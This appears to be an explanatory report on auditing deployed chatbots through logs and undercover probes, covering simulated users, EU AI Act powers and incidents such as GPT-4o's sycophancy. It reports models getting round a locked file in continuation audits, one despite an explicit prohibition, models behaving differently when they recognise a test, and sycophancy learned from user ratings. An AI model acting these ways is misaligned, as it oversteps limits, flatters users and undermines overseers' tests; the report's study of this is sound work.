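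The measured gap is smaller in customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, then compared them with 31 simulators. The chatbot, built on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the easiest one. An auditor using that simulator would have reported a failure rate of 22 per cent, when the rate with people was 36 per cent.

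The simulators were easier for the chatbot to handle than people were. They tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers before the chatbot asked, while people said they needed help with a return and waited. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 and 29 per cent of people's messages. People also scolded the chatbot when its replies were ridiculous, whereas simulators more often tried a different approach.

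A bad simulator can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour all produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated role. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often a chatbot succeeds with real people. The study tested a chatbot built on GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks. On tasks the chatbot never completed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31 per cent of participants in the United States. On tasks it completed 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with only 39 per cent of US participants.

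Part of this may be luck. The researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent will fail all five about a third of the time. Such a task would then look easier with any new customers, human or simulated. The average success rates were close, at 45 per cent for the US participants and 50 per cent for the simulated users (the choice of tasks fixed the second figure). An airline using simulated users could therefore estimate its overall success rate almost correctly and still be wrong about which questions cause failures.

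The average also hides differences between customers. The chatbot succeeded with 51 per cent of speakers of Standard American English and 39 per cent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The typical error in the simulated results was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second, so simulation was least accurate for the people the chatbot served worst. Switching the model that played the customer also changed the success rate, from 67 to 76 per cent on the full set of 115 retail tasks.

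All of these people were acting out a task. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied a deployed product, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, but the shopping errands were still hypothetical. Forty people used Rufus to shop, and the researchers built a simulated twin of each person from survey answers about background, personality and shopping habits. The twins sent about as many messages per session as the people did (2.1 against 1.9), but they clicked on more recommended products and asked six times as many of the follow-up questions that Rufus suggested.

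A twin chose the same product as its human in only 1.3 per cent of cases, but Amazon sells so many monitors that the same person might pick a different one next week. The feedback is better evidence that the twins differ from people. People complained, for instance, that Rufus had got their gender wrong and recommended the wrong clothes. The twins rarely reported frustration and mostly praised how well Rufus organised its suggestions.

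Better instructions for the simulator are an obvious remedy, but the results so far are mixed. Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the gap for some groups by telling simulated users to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues wrote a more human persona based on their own findings, and some features did become more lifelike. But on their 100-point index of likeness to real users, the simulator fell from 70.9 to 64.6. (People compared with other people score 92.7.)

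Their main recommendation, which is more dependable, is for the auditor to run the full set of tests with simulators, have people repeat a smaller set that covers every subject and includes easy and hard tasks, and report whether the conclusions still hold. For the airline, the people repeating the tests should include some who write in different dialects or in a second language. Using two or three simulator models will show how much the result depends on the simulator, but the models may all be too polite in the same way.

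### The same model by a different route

A developer interface lets software send messages straight to a language model. It is faster and cheaper to test than a website, but it bypasses the product's system prompt (its standing instructions), document search and filters. It may also leave out the chatbot's memory of earlier chats and the customer's account history.

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release test of Verily Health's assistant that left out part of the product. The assistant is designed to fetch and summarise a patient's medical records, but in the test it received allergies, recent diagnoses and other details in ready-made fields. It recommended too low a level of care in 28 of 406 urgent cases, or 6.9 per cent. The test could not reveal any additional mistakes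 the product would make in finding or summarising the records.

The route a probe takes to a model can also cause errors. When Anthropic ran Petri on GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, the two models often got the format of their tool calls wrong. A model that can't operate its tools can't misuse them, so a low score for harmful actions would have been little evidence of safety. In the medical study, too, participants used a chat page that the researchers had connected to the models' developer interfaces, so the results don't directly describe ChatGPT as the public uses it.

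None of these cases shows how much the route changes the answers. Whether a probe finds too many failures or too few will depend on what the test route leaves out. If the airline tests the model without the website's output filter, it will count false refund promises that the filter would have stopped. If it tests with an account created yesterday, it may miss a failure that occurs only when a customer has two bookings, one flown and one cancelled. Tests through the right website may still miss failures in a new version, because companies often try out new versions on some of their customers, and a handful of test accounts could all get the old one.

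The remedy is to send probes through the chat window customers use, from accounts with believable histories, and then check that the logged model and prompt versions match those in ordinary chats. An airline that needs the developer interface for speed can first measure how much failure rates differ between the two routes. If it asks the same refund question 100 times by each route, and the true failure rates are 30 and 15 per cent, it has nearly a three in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Detecting a smaller difference takes more runs.

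### When the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during an audit, for example by being more careful. In 2025, Anthropic warned that evaluation awareness complicated some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's Petri results. It expected the model's scores for behaviour such as self-preservation to be slight underestimates, though this was a judgement and not a measured correction. The concern applied mostly to extreme or implausible scenarios, so it is probably somewhat less serious for an airline whose probes ask about refunds.

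Even so, a mundane probe can contain clues that it is a test. The booking reference may be TEST001, or the customer may recite every relevant fact in perfect order. Such clues are easy to remove, but it is much harder to invent a whole working environment, with files, colleagues and a history, that a capable model will treat as real.

Continuation audits reuse real sessions, so most of the test conversation doesn't have to be invented. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts from public records of people working with a coding agent. The auditor chooses a behaviour to look for, and a language model picks a natural place to cut the session. An auditing model then continues from the cut for up to three exchanges, writing the user's messages and the tool results in the style of the original session. A judge reads everything but scores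 only what the tested model did after the cut.

The 900 audits covered 100 sessions, three models and three situations. A judge model compared transcripts with genuine sessions and guessed which was more realistic. It picked the continuations in 42 per cent of these comparisons and the sessions they came from in 43 per cent, so the added part made the transcripts seem hardly any less realistic. It picked scenes that the auditing model built from scratch only 29 per cent of the time.

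A scan of the 900 audits found five in which the tested model's output questioned whether the situation was artificial, and none in which it stated outright that the model was being tested. The same scan flagged one of 100 unaltered real sessions, so the rate in the audits was no higher than in the real sessions.

That is the most encouraging measurement here, but it would count a model as unaware if it suspected a test and didn't say so. The realism scores have a similar weakness, because they come from a judge model, and the tested model may notice things that the judge missed. All the sessions came from Claude Code and none of the tested models was a Claude model, so a model could have noticed that it hadn't written the earlier messages attributed to it. Lim and Neo did not measure whether this happened.

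The models' behaviour offers some indirect evidence that they weren't behaving better because they were being tested. When a task required editing a file that somebody had locked, the three models got round the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, two of the models stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13.

An airline could adapt the method by cutting off a stored chat just after the chatbot has found the booking, then having a simulated customer ask for a refund. This differs from replaying a chat, which resends the customer's recorded messages. The airline would first have to remove personal details and create a matching booking. It would also need a private copy of the chatbot, since a visitor to the website can't insert earlier messages into a live chat. The test would have a realistic history but would bypass the ordinary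 chat window, so the airline should keep running some probes there too.

### When the operator notices the tester

A chatbot's operator could detect probes and give them better answers than real users get, much as shop staff try to spot mystery shoppers. This would take very little work, since the operator would need only a list of test accounts and a rule that sends them to a better model. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during them. For chatbots, this kind of detection is a plausible risk but not an established practice.

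A company's own probes may also get different answers from the ones real users get. If an airline pays its chatbot team a bonus for passing nightly probes, the team has a reason to find out which accounts send them. The auditors should create accounts the way customers do, send messages at varying times, and tag the test sessions in the log only after grading the answers.

Tuning to known probes is harder to prevent, because developers can do it with good intentions. For example, a developer might respond to a failed probe by adding a line to the chatbot's instructions about customers who "got home on Sunday". The probe passes the next night, but a customer who landed this morning still gets the wrong answer. Auditors run probes to find problems that developers can fix, so they have to check whether a fix covers the situation or only the probe's wording.

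Researchers have the same trouble with public tests, which can end up in a model's training data. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o for their chatbot partly because it came out a month before τ-bench. The success rate rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, but they couldn't tell whether the rise came from its greater ability or from its having already seen the tasks. Bean and colleagues wrote new medical scenarios to avoid the problem.

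The airline can measure tuning by keeping some probes secret. It writes 80 probes, picks 40 at random, and shows only those to the chatbot's developers. Suppose that after a few months the chatbot fails two of the disclosed probes and 12 of the secret ones. Because the split was random, the secret probes are unlikely to be much harder, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The fixes have evidently not carried over to new questions. Once the airline tells the developers that the chatbot failed a secret probe, it has to treat that probe as known and write a replacement.

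### Too harsh or too lenient

| Source of the difference | Makes the audit too lenient | Makes the audit too harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer | Gives every fact, stays polite, never misunderstands | Muddles its own task, or presses harder than customers do |
| Different route | Leaves out a faulty document search or a complicated account history | Leaves out a filter or document that corrects the answer |
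| Model notices the test | Takes more care than usual | Treats the scene as fiction and plays along |
| Operator notices the tester | Gives test accounts better service, or fixes only the known questions | Blocks or slows accounts that send repeated messages |

Several studies have measured how lenient simulated customers are, but the suggestion that a model might treat a fictional-looking scene as role-play is a guess. On balance, an ordinary probe audit is more likely to understate a chatbot's failure rate than to overstate it. The main exception is a set of probes designed to make the chatbot fail, such as AgenTest's pushy customers, which will usually produce a higher failure rate than real customers experience.

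Errors in how a probe is set up don't reliably cancel out. If an airline tests with simulated customers who are more polite than real ones, and also bypasses the website's filter, the reported failure rate could be too high, too low or about right by accident. It is better to fix one error at a time and measure how much the rate changes.

### Is one failure enough?

Differences between test customers and real ones may not matter when a probe finds a serious failure on the live website, because the probe only has to show that the failure is possible. If the chatbot promises a forbidden refund to a test customer who asked an ordinary question, the airline has something to fix, however unusual the customer was. The failure is, if anything, more worrying when the test customer was polite and supplied every fact.

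But the argument applies only to probes that fail. If 40 probes pass a lenient test, the airline still doesn't know whether customers are safe. The failure must also be one that could reach a customer, which isn't certain if the auditor found it through a developer interface that lacks the deployed system's filters.

Showing that a language model can fail doesn't establish much, because it may give an unsafe answer only after dozens of safe ones. An airline that searches long enough will find more possible failures than it has time to fix, and it will need to know which ones its customers encounter.

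A team that relies on simulated users may fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The chatbot alone was at fault in 49 per cent of the simulated failures and 24 per cent of the human ones. In most of the other human failures, the person had been ambiguous, misunderstood something or followed only part of the task. A team working from the simulated failures would concentrate on the chatbot's mistakes, but teaching it to ask clarifying questions might help more customers.

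## Who can run each kind of audit

An auditor needs the log to read real customers' failed conversations, and usually only the airline and the companies that run its chat software have it. Anyone who can open the chat window can run a probe audit by asking about a refund, as a customer would, and saving the reply.

| Who | Log audit | Probe audit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, within privacy law | Yes, with test bookings and a view of the tool calls |
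| Model supplier | Only messages its contract lets it keep | Yes, as a customer |
| Hired auditor | If the operator provides the records | Yes, with the operator's help if needed |
| Regulator | If the law lets it demand the records and they still exist | Yes, undercover where the law allows |
| Journalist or researcher | Only chats that customers donate | Yes, but sees only the replies and may breach the terms of service |

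Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the ability to send a system any query and see its answer without examining how it works. Black-box tests expose no source code or customer data, cost relatively little to repeat, and still work after the developer replaces the model. But these tests can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

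Customers often have less access than that. An outsider who wants to ask about a refund on a real, completed trip has to buy a ticket and take the flight. Without a booking, the outsider can ask only general questions, and the chatbot may never run the look-up that goes wrong.

### The operator and the companies it pays

The airline has the best access, because it controls the log, the test bookings and the record of tool calls. It can also buy monitoring tools, and Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market that includes some open source ones. But the airline isn't independent, since the people who read the log may report to the manager who chose the chatbot.

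The company that supplies the language model receives customers' messages to answer them, but its contract may bar it from keeping them. If it is allowed to read them, it can look for faults that recur across many companies' products. It is less able to judge an airline's answer about a refund, because it sees only the policies and booking records that the airline's software sends with each request.

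A hired auditor has whatever access the contract provides. The main risk in a log audit is that an airline choosing the conversations can leave out the embarrassing ones. The auditor should first get a list of every conversation number for the month and compare its length with the web server's count of chats. The auditor can then request transcripts for a random sample from the list. In a probe audit, the auditor should not tell the chatbot's developers the test dates or accounts, because they might give those accounts better service.

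### What an EU regulator can do

If an airline's chatbot misinforms passengers in the EU about refunds, a consumer protection authority is the regulator most likely to act. Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, on cooperation between these authorities, requires member states to let them make test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary, and demand relevant documents and data. The regulation covers infringements that affect consumers outside the trader's own country, and an airline's chatbot could easily misinform such consumers. An authority could therefore question the chatbot while posing as a passenger, then ask the airline for the log.

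The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides similar powers through the rules on product safety inspections. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's current text, applies those rules to every AI system the Act covers, treating the system as a product. The Act requires little of an ordinary customer chatbot beyond making clear that it is an AI, which an inspector can check by opening a chat.

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 contains the inspection rules. Article 14 lets authorities acquire samples, "including under a cover identity", and reverse-engineer them (EUR-Lex, 2024). Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do both remotely. They can also demand data on a product's compliance in any format and inspect premises unannounced.

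Neither article explains how to sample a chatbot's responses. Both are most naturally read as allowing an inspector to open an account under a false name and question the chatbot, but a company could still dispute how many messages the inspector may send. Authorities must use these powers proportionately and within data protection law, and a member state may require its authority to apply to a court first.

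For high-risk systems, Article 74 also gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to develop the system. The article doesn't mention customers' conversations, so an authority that wants to read them would probably rely on its general power to demand data. An authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other tests and audits have proved insufficient.

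The responsible authority depends on who built the system. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority, with some exceptions, when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. An airline that builds its chatbot on a rented model would normally answer to a national authority. If that authority is investigating a high-risk system and can't get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must reply within 30 days with any information it considers relevant.

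Amendments that took effect in July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, give the AI Office the same undercover power for the systems it supervises. The Office can also hire outside auditors and order a company to explain its system and retain data, so it can stop the company from deleting conversations before the Office reads them. If a company ignores a formal demand for information, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover.

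The AI Office must notify the company when it opens a formal investigation, but it can use its powers before then. It would do best to send undercover probes before it gives notice, while the company has no particular reason to look for them.

### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

The power to demand logs is of little use if none were kept, and the AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. A chatbot that answers questions about refunds would not normally qualify, but one that decides whether a bank customer is creditworthy probably would.

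| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Anyone designing a high-risk system | The system can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |

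The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own brand could be both.

The 2026 amendments postpone Articles 12, 19 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the articles apply from 2 August 2028.

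Article 72 has not been postponed, but it probably has little practical effect for now. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, the monitoring data must let the provider check the system against requirements that the amendments have postponed. The amendments have also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline, to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

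These duties may not apply to many existing systems until later, because the amended Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Even a log that satisfies the Act may record too little for a log audit. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the system to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation. It specifies minimum contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use. A bank could argue that logging only times and error codes satisfies Article 12 for its chatbot, but an auditor couldn't use that log to check what the chatbot told a customer about a loan. The bank would find it harder to explain how it meets Article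 72 with such a log.

Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law requires otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers only logs that the deployer controls. If a software supplier holds the conversations, the deployer should make sure its contract entitles it to a copy.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that those policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A company can test this in an afternoon by asking staff to find one conversation from five months ago.

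Moffatt's case shows how much the retention period matters. If Air Canada had deleted chats after 30 days, it would have lost its copy eight weeks before Moffatt sent the screenshot. If it had kept them for six months, it would still have had the conversation then, but not when the tribunal decided the case in 2024.

### Rules that require testing

EU market surveillance rules let regulators test undercover but don't require them to. A US rule adopted in 2024 does require undercover testing, though of Medicaid managed care plans rather than chatbots. States pay these private health plans to look after people on Medicaid. Each state must hire an organisation independent of both its Medicaid agency and the plans to run a secret shopper survey every year. The survey checks whether each plan's directory of doctors is accurate and how soon a patient could get an appointment. As adopted, the requirement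 begins in 2028.

A plan passes on waiting times if it meets the standard at least 90 per cent of the time. For routine primary care, states may allow a wait of at most 15 business days. A similar pass mark for chatbots would need to apply to each subject separately, because otherwise the airline's chatbot would easily pass while misleading three in ten customers who ask about refunds after travel.

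Australia's technical standard for government AI requires something close to both methods. *Statement 38* requires agencies to test a system periodically after deployment and have a clear framework for managing any problems. They must also monitor inputs and outputs for misuse, the disclosure of sensitive information and other harms, and look for gaps in the data, for example by checking whether some groups of people aren't using the system at all.

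But *Statement 38* doesn't specify how often to test or require the tester to pose as a member of the public. An agency could satisfy its wording with a quarterly test that the chatbot's developers run themselves. The monitoring requirement is closer to a log audit, but software that scans for abusive language could meet part of it without checking whether any answers were correct.

### Privacy and short retention

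Customers tell chatbots things they wouldn't expect a stranger to read. A question about bereavement fares mentions a death, and a request to change a flight may mention an illness. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to review such conversations, but it doesn't always need consent. It must also tell customers how it uses their data, read no more than it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Stricter rules apply to health information.

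Removing names and booking numbers protects customers but can make an answer impossible to check. A reviewer can't tell whether a refund was due without knowing whether the customer had flown. The airline can solve this by having software look up the booking and replace its number with the few facts the rule needs, such as "economy, both flights taken". *Statement 38* also requires that only authorised users do human review.

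Short retention is a problem mainly for auditors who start late. If the airline deletes chats after 30 days, it should draw a sample every week and check it before those chats are deleted. It can then keep the verdicts and counts, which needn't identify anyone. But it can't apply a new rule to deleted conversations, so it may never find out when a newly discovered fault began.

Probes avoid most of these difficulties because the customer is invented. One exception is a probe that tests whether the chatbot will reveal another passenger's travel plans. That passenger has to be invented too, because if the chatbot reveals a real passenger's plans, the test itself breaches that person's privacy.

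### Outsiders, terms of service and fake customers

A journalist or researcher can get some real conversations by asking customers to donate them. In the EU, customers can also use the GDPR to request a copy of their personal data, which would normally include their chats. Like complaints, donated chats can show that a failure happened but not how common it is. EU law gives researchers special access to data from very large online platforms, as Cen and Alur note, but an airline's website isn't one.

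Many websites' terms of service forbid automated or false accounts, so a company can close the accounts of outsiders who send probes or sue them for breach of contract. Criminal law is less of a threat in the United States than researchers once feared. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), which concerned a plan to test job websites for discrimination using fictitious accounts, a federal court held that merely breaking a site's terms was not a crime under the main US computer fraud law. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. An outsider can reduce the risk by having people type a few questions by hand, but this makes rare failures much harder to find.

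Fake customers also take up employees' time. Suppose the airline runs each of its 80 probes eight times a night, which makes 640 conversations. If the chatbot hands 10 per cent of those to staff and each takes six minutes, staff spend more than six hours a night on fake customers, and real customers may wait longer.

The airline can avoid most of this by ending each probe as soon as the chatbot offers to transfer the tester to an employee, and by testing the hand-over only occasionally and at quiet times. An outsider should also stop there, unless the audit is about the employee's answer. Test bookings also need care, because an unpaid reservation can keep a real passenger off a full flight.

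## What each kind of audit has found in deployed chatbots

Companies rarely let outsiders read their logs, so most published findings from real conversations come from the operators, while most published probe findings come from outsiders. The most detailed published log audit is probably of a small German chatbot that handles fewer than 50 messages a day.

### A Parkinson's information chatbot

In November 2025 the German foundation Parkinson Stiftung launched jAImes, a free chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease and their relatives. It gives general information, and its instructions forbid it to diagnose, advise on doses or suggest treatment changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 talked to the user, and a second model, Mistral Small 3.2, drew the answers from 221 documents. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examined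 all 2,035 conversations from 11 November 2025 to 20 March 2026. The models, instructions and documents stayed the same throughout, so the results describe a single system.

After the period ended, a third model, Mistral Medium, rated every conversation, with 1,803 (88.6 per cent) rated good, 224 partly adequate and eight inadequate. It also flagged 212 for human review. One of the researchers read these, along with 12 others in which users had left negative feedback, and passed 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical failures.

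Three of the five conversations involved users who had said they were suicidal. Two of these users got emergency contacts, but the neurologists judged that the chatbot had not followed its crisis procedure closely enough. The third, who had recently been diagnosed with Parkinson's, got no crisis contact. In another conversation, the chatbot gave wrong facts about a clinical trial. In the last, a safety filter cut off an exchange that looked like an attempt to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules.

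The neurologists then read 100 random conversations from the 1,803 the model had rated good, and found critical errors in four. The chatbot had recommended memantine inappropriately for dementia in Parkinson's disease, suggested amantadine for tremor, although it isn't a first-choice drug for that, misstated how long a slow-release form of levodopa lasts, and confused one medicine with another. A patient would have trouble spotting any of these errors, which may help to explain why 89 per cent of user ratings were positive.

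Each of those four conversations represents about 18 others. At that rate, the "good" group would contain about 72 critical errors, with a 95 per cent range from 29 to 177. Without the random sample, the audit would have reported only five critical failures in 2,035 conversations. Lange and colleagues are right to warn against adding the five to the four, because the five came from a search for problems and the four from a random sample.

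The audit was not fully independent, because the chatbot's developer and the foundation's president are both among its authors. Only the two neurologists decided which failures were critical. Neither has a commercial, financial or governance tie to the developer or the foundation, but both are also authors and belong to the same hospital department as the foundation's president. The developer also wrote the rubric that Mistral Medium used, so a risk the developer overlooked could have been missing from both the chatbot's instructions and the test of its answers.

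The audit was also slow. Nobody monitored the conversations during the 129 days, so a message about suicide could have waited months for a human reader, and because users were anonymous, nobody could have contacted the person afterwards. The foundation strengthened the crisis procedure on 21 and 22 March. When the team repeated the conversation in which the chatbot had left out crisis contacts, it followed the procedure. During the same maintenance, the foundation replaced Mistral Small 3.2 and changed how the system searches its library, so the 4 per cent figure applies only to the earlier version. The audit also didn't track what patients did with the advice.

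### OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI has far more conversations to study but has published much less about how it checks them. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of serious distress and how much an update to GPT-5 improved the replies.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor replies in live traffic |
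|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

(For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes hints of suicidal thoughts.)

These small percentages represent a lot of people. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 0.15 per cent of that is 750,000. But the shares of users and messages don't measure failures, because someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may get an excellent reply.

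Only the last column concerns the quality of the replies, and it gives changes without the underlying rates. A 65 per cent fall could mean that poor replies dropped from 40 per cent to 14, or from 4 per cent to 1.4. The column compares the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the update that, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), went live on 3 October.

OpenAI also ran the models on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations for each kind of distress. The results give a rough check on the live figures, because both should move in the same direction. On psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 92 per cent, so poor replies fell by 89 per cent. They fell by 61 per cent on suicide and 94 per cent on emotional reliance. The tests and the live traffic both point to an improvement, but its size differs between them, most of all on psychosis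 and mania. OpenAI warns that the test error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, because it chose the cases for their difficulty.

Clinicians also compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5, depending on the subject. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so some of what OpenAI counts as a failure depends on who is judging.

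OpenAI admits that small differences in method can change these estimates greatly, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. It doesn't state how many conversations it sampled, or the sensitivity and specificity of its checker. These figures matter because the cases are rare. If signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01 per cent of messages, a checker that wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 will produce about ten false flags for every real case. The estimates are best read as orders of magnitude.

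### Updates and faults that tests missed

Favourable test results outweighed a correct suspicion about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the results of each check.

| Check | Timing | Signal |
|---|---|---|
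| Fixed tests of the model | Before release | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Before release | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Before release | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy |
| Monitoring of early use and feedback | 26–27 April | The behaviour clearly fell short |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. A few experts were uneasy about the new version, but its metrics were good, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

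The user trial had a weakness that adding more users would not have fixed. The update included training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used the same kind of ratings to judge the result, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Sharma and colleagues later saw a related problem in users' ratings of Claude, where worrying conversations got more thumbs-up than average.

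A probe could have tested for sycophancy before the release, for example by describing a reckless plan and checking whether the model objected. A probe from a new account might still have understated the problem, because OpenAI found that stored memories of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's pre-release checks had a gap, but we don't know how common the failure was, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of conversations affected or the share of replies that were sycophantic. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model.

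Anthropic's turn came that summer. In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests, but a routine change to traffic handling raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August.
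- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. It affected Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.
- A fault in compiler software, which Anthropic triggered while improving how Claude picks its next word, sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

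Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an affected answer could still pass. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, and the last routing fix reached customers on Amazon's cloud service on 18 September.

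The 0.8 and 16 per cent figures are shares of requests that went to the wrong servers. Many of the resulting answers may have been fine, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were bad. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so the fault affected some users repeatedly. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

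With the routing fault at 0.8 per cent, nightly probes would have needed 373 separate sessions for a 95 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. At 16 per cent, they would have needed 18. A probe that reached a wrong server would also have had to produce a visibly worse answer to reveal the fault. The stray characters would have been much easier to find in the log. Code could have searched English conversations for Thai script, excluding those about translation, without any engineer reading a private chat. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters before each release and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

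Anthropic published a similar account in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints about Claude Code and two related products to three separate changes, and dates the last fix to 20 April. According to InfoQ (2026), neither Anthropic's internal evaluations nor its employees' use of the product had caught any of the three. One change limited how wordy the answers could be.

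Claude's developer interface wasn't affected, so an outside auditor who tested Claude through it that month could have run thousands of probes without detecting the worse answers people were getting in Claude Code.

### Outsiders' questions

Outside auditors have mostly asked about subjects where a wrong answer can harm the user's finances or health. In March 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, reported on a chatbot for business owners that New York City had launched in autumn 2023 using Microsoft's AI service. The chatbot had told reporters that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online, but in January 2026 its new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

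Testers could check the chatbot's answers against the law, so a few questions were enough to show that it could be wrong, but not how often it misled real business owners.

The UK consumer organisation Which? cast a wider net in September 2025. It put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, explains that the testers opened a clean browser for every question and recorded each search on video. Specialists then marked the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. (Google showed an overview for only 28 of the 40 questions.)

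Some questions contained a deliberate mistake. One asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", although the annual limit for this type of tax-free savings account was £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the error, but ChatGPT and Copilot missed it and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

All the tools wrongly suggested that passengers are owed compensation for delayed or cancelled flights only if the airline was at fault. The airline has to prove extraordinary circumstances, and a passenger may still be owed money if the airline could reasonably have avoided the disruption. An auditor who compared the chatbots with one another, without preparing an ideal answer, might have passed them all because they agreed.

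Which? asked each question once, so ChatGPT might have caught the ISA error on another try. It also published examples and overall scores, with Perplexity highest and Meta AI lowest, but Laughlin doesn't give the share of answers that contained a factual error.

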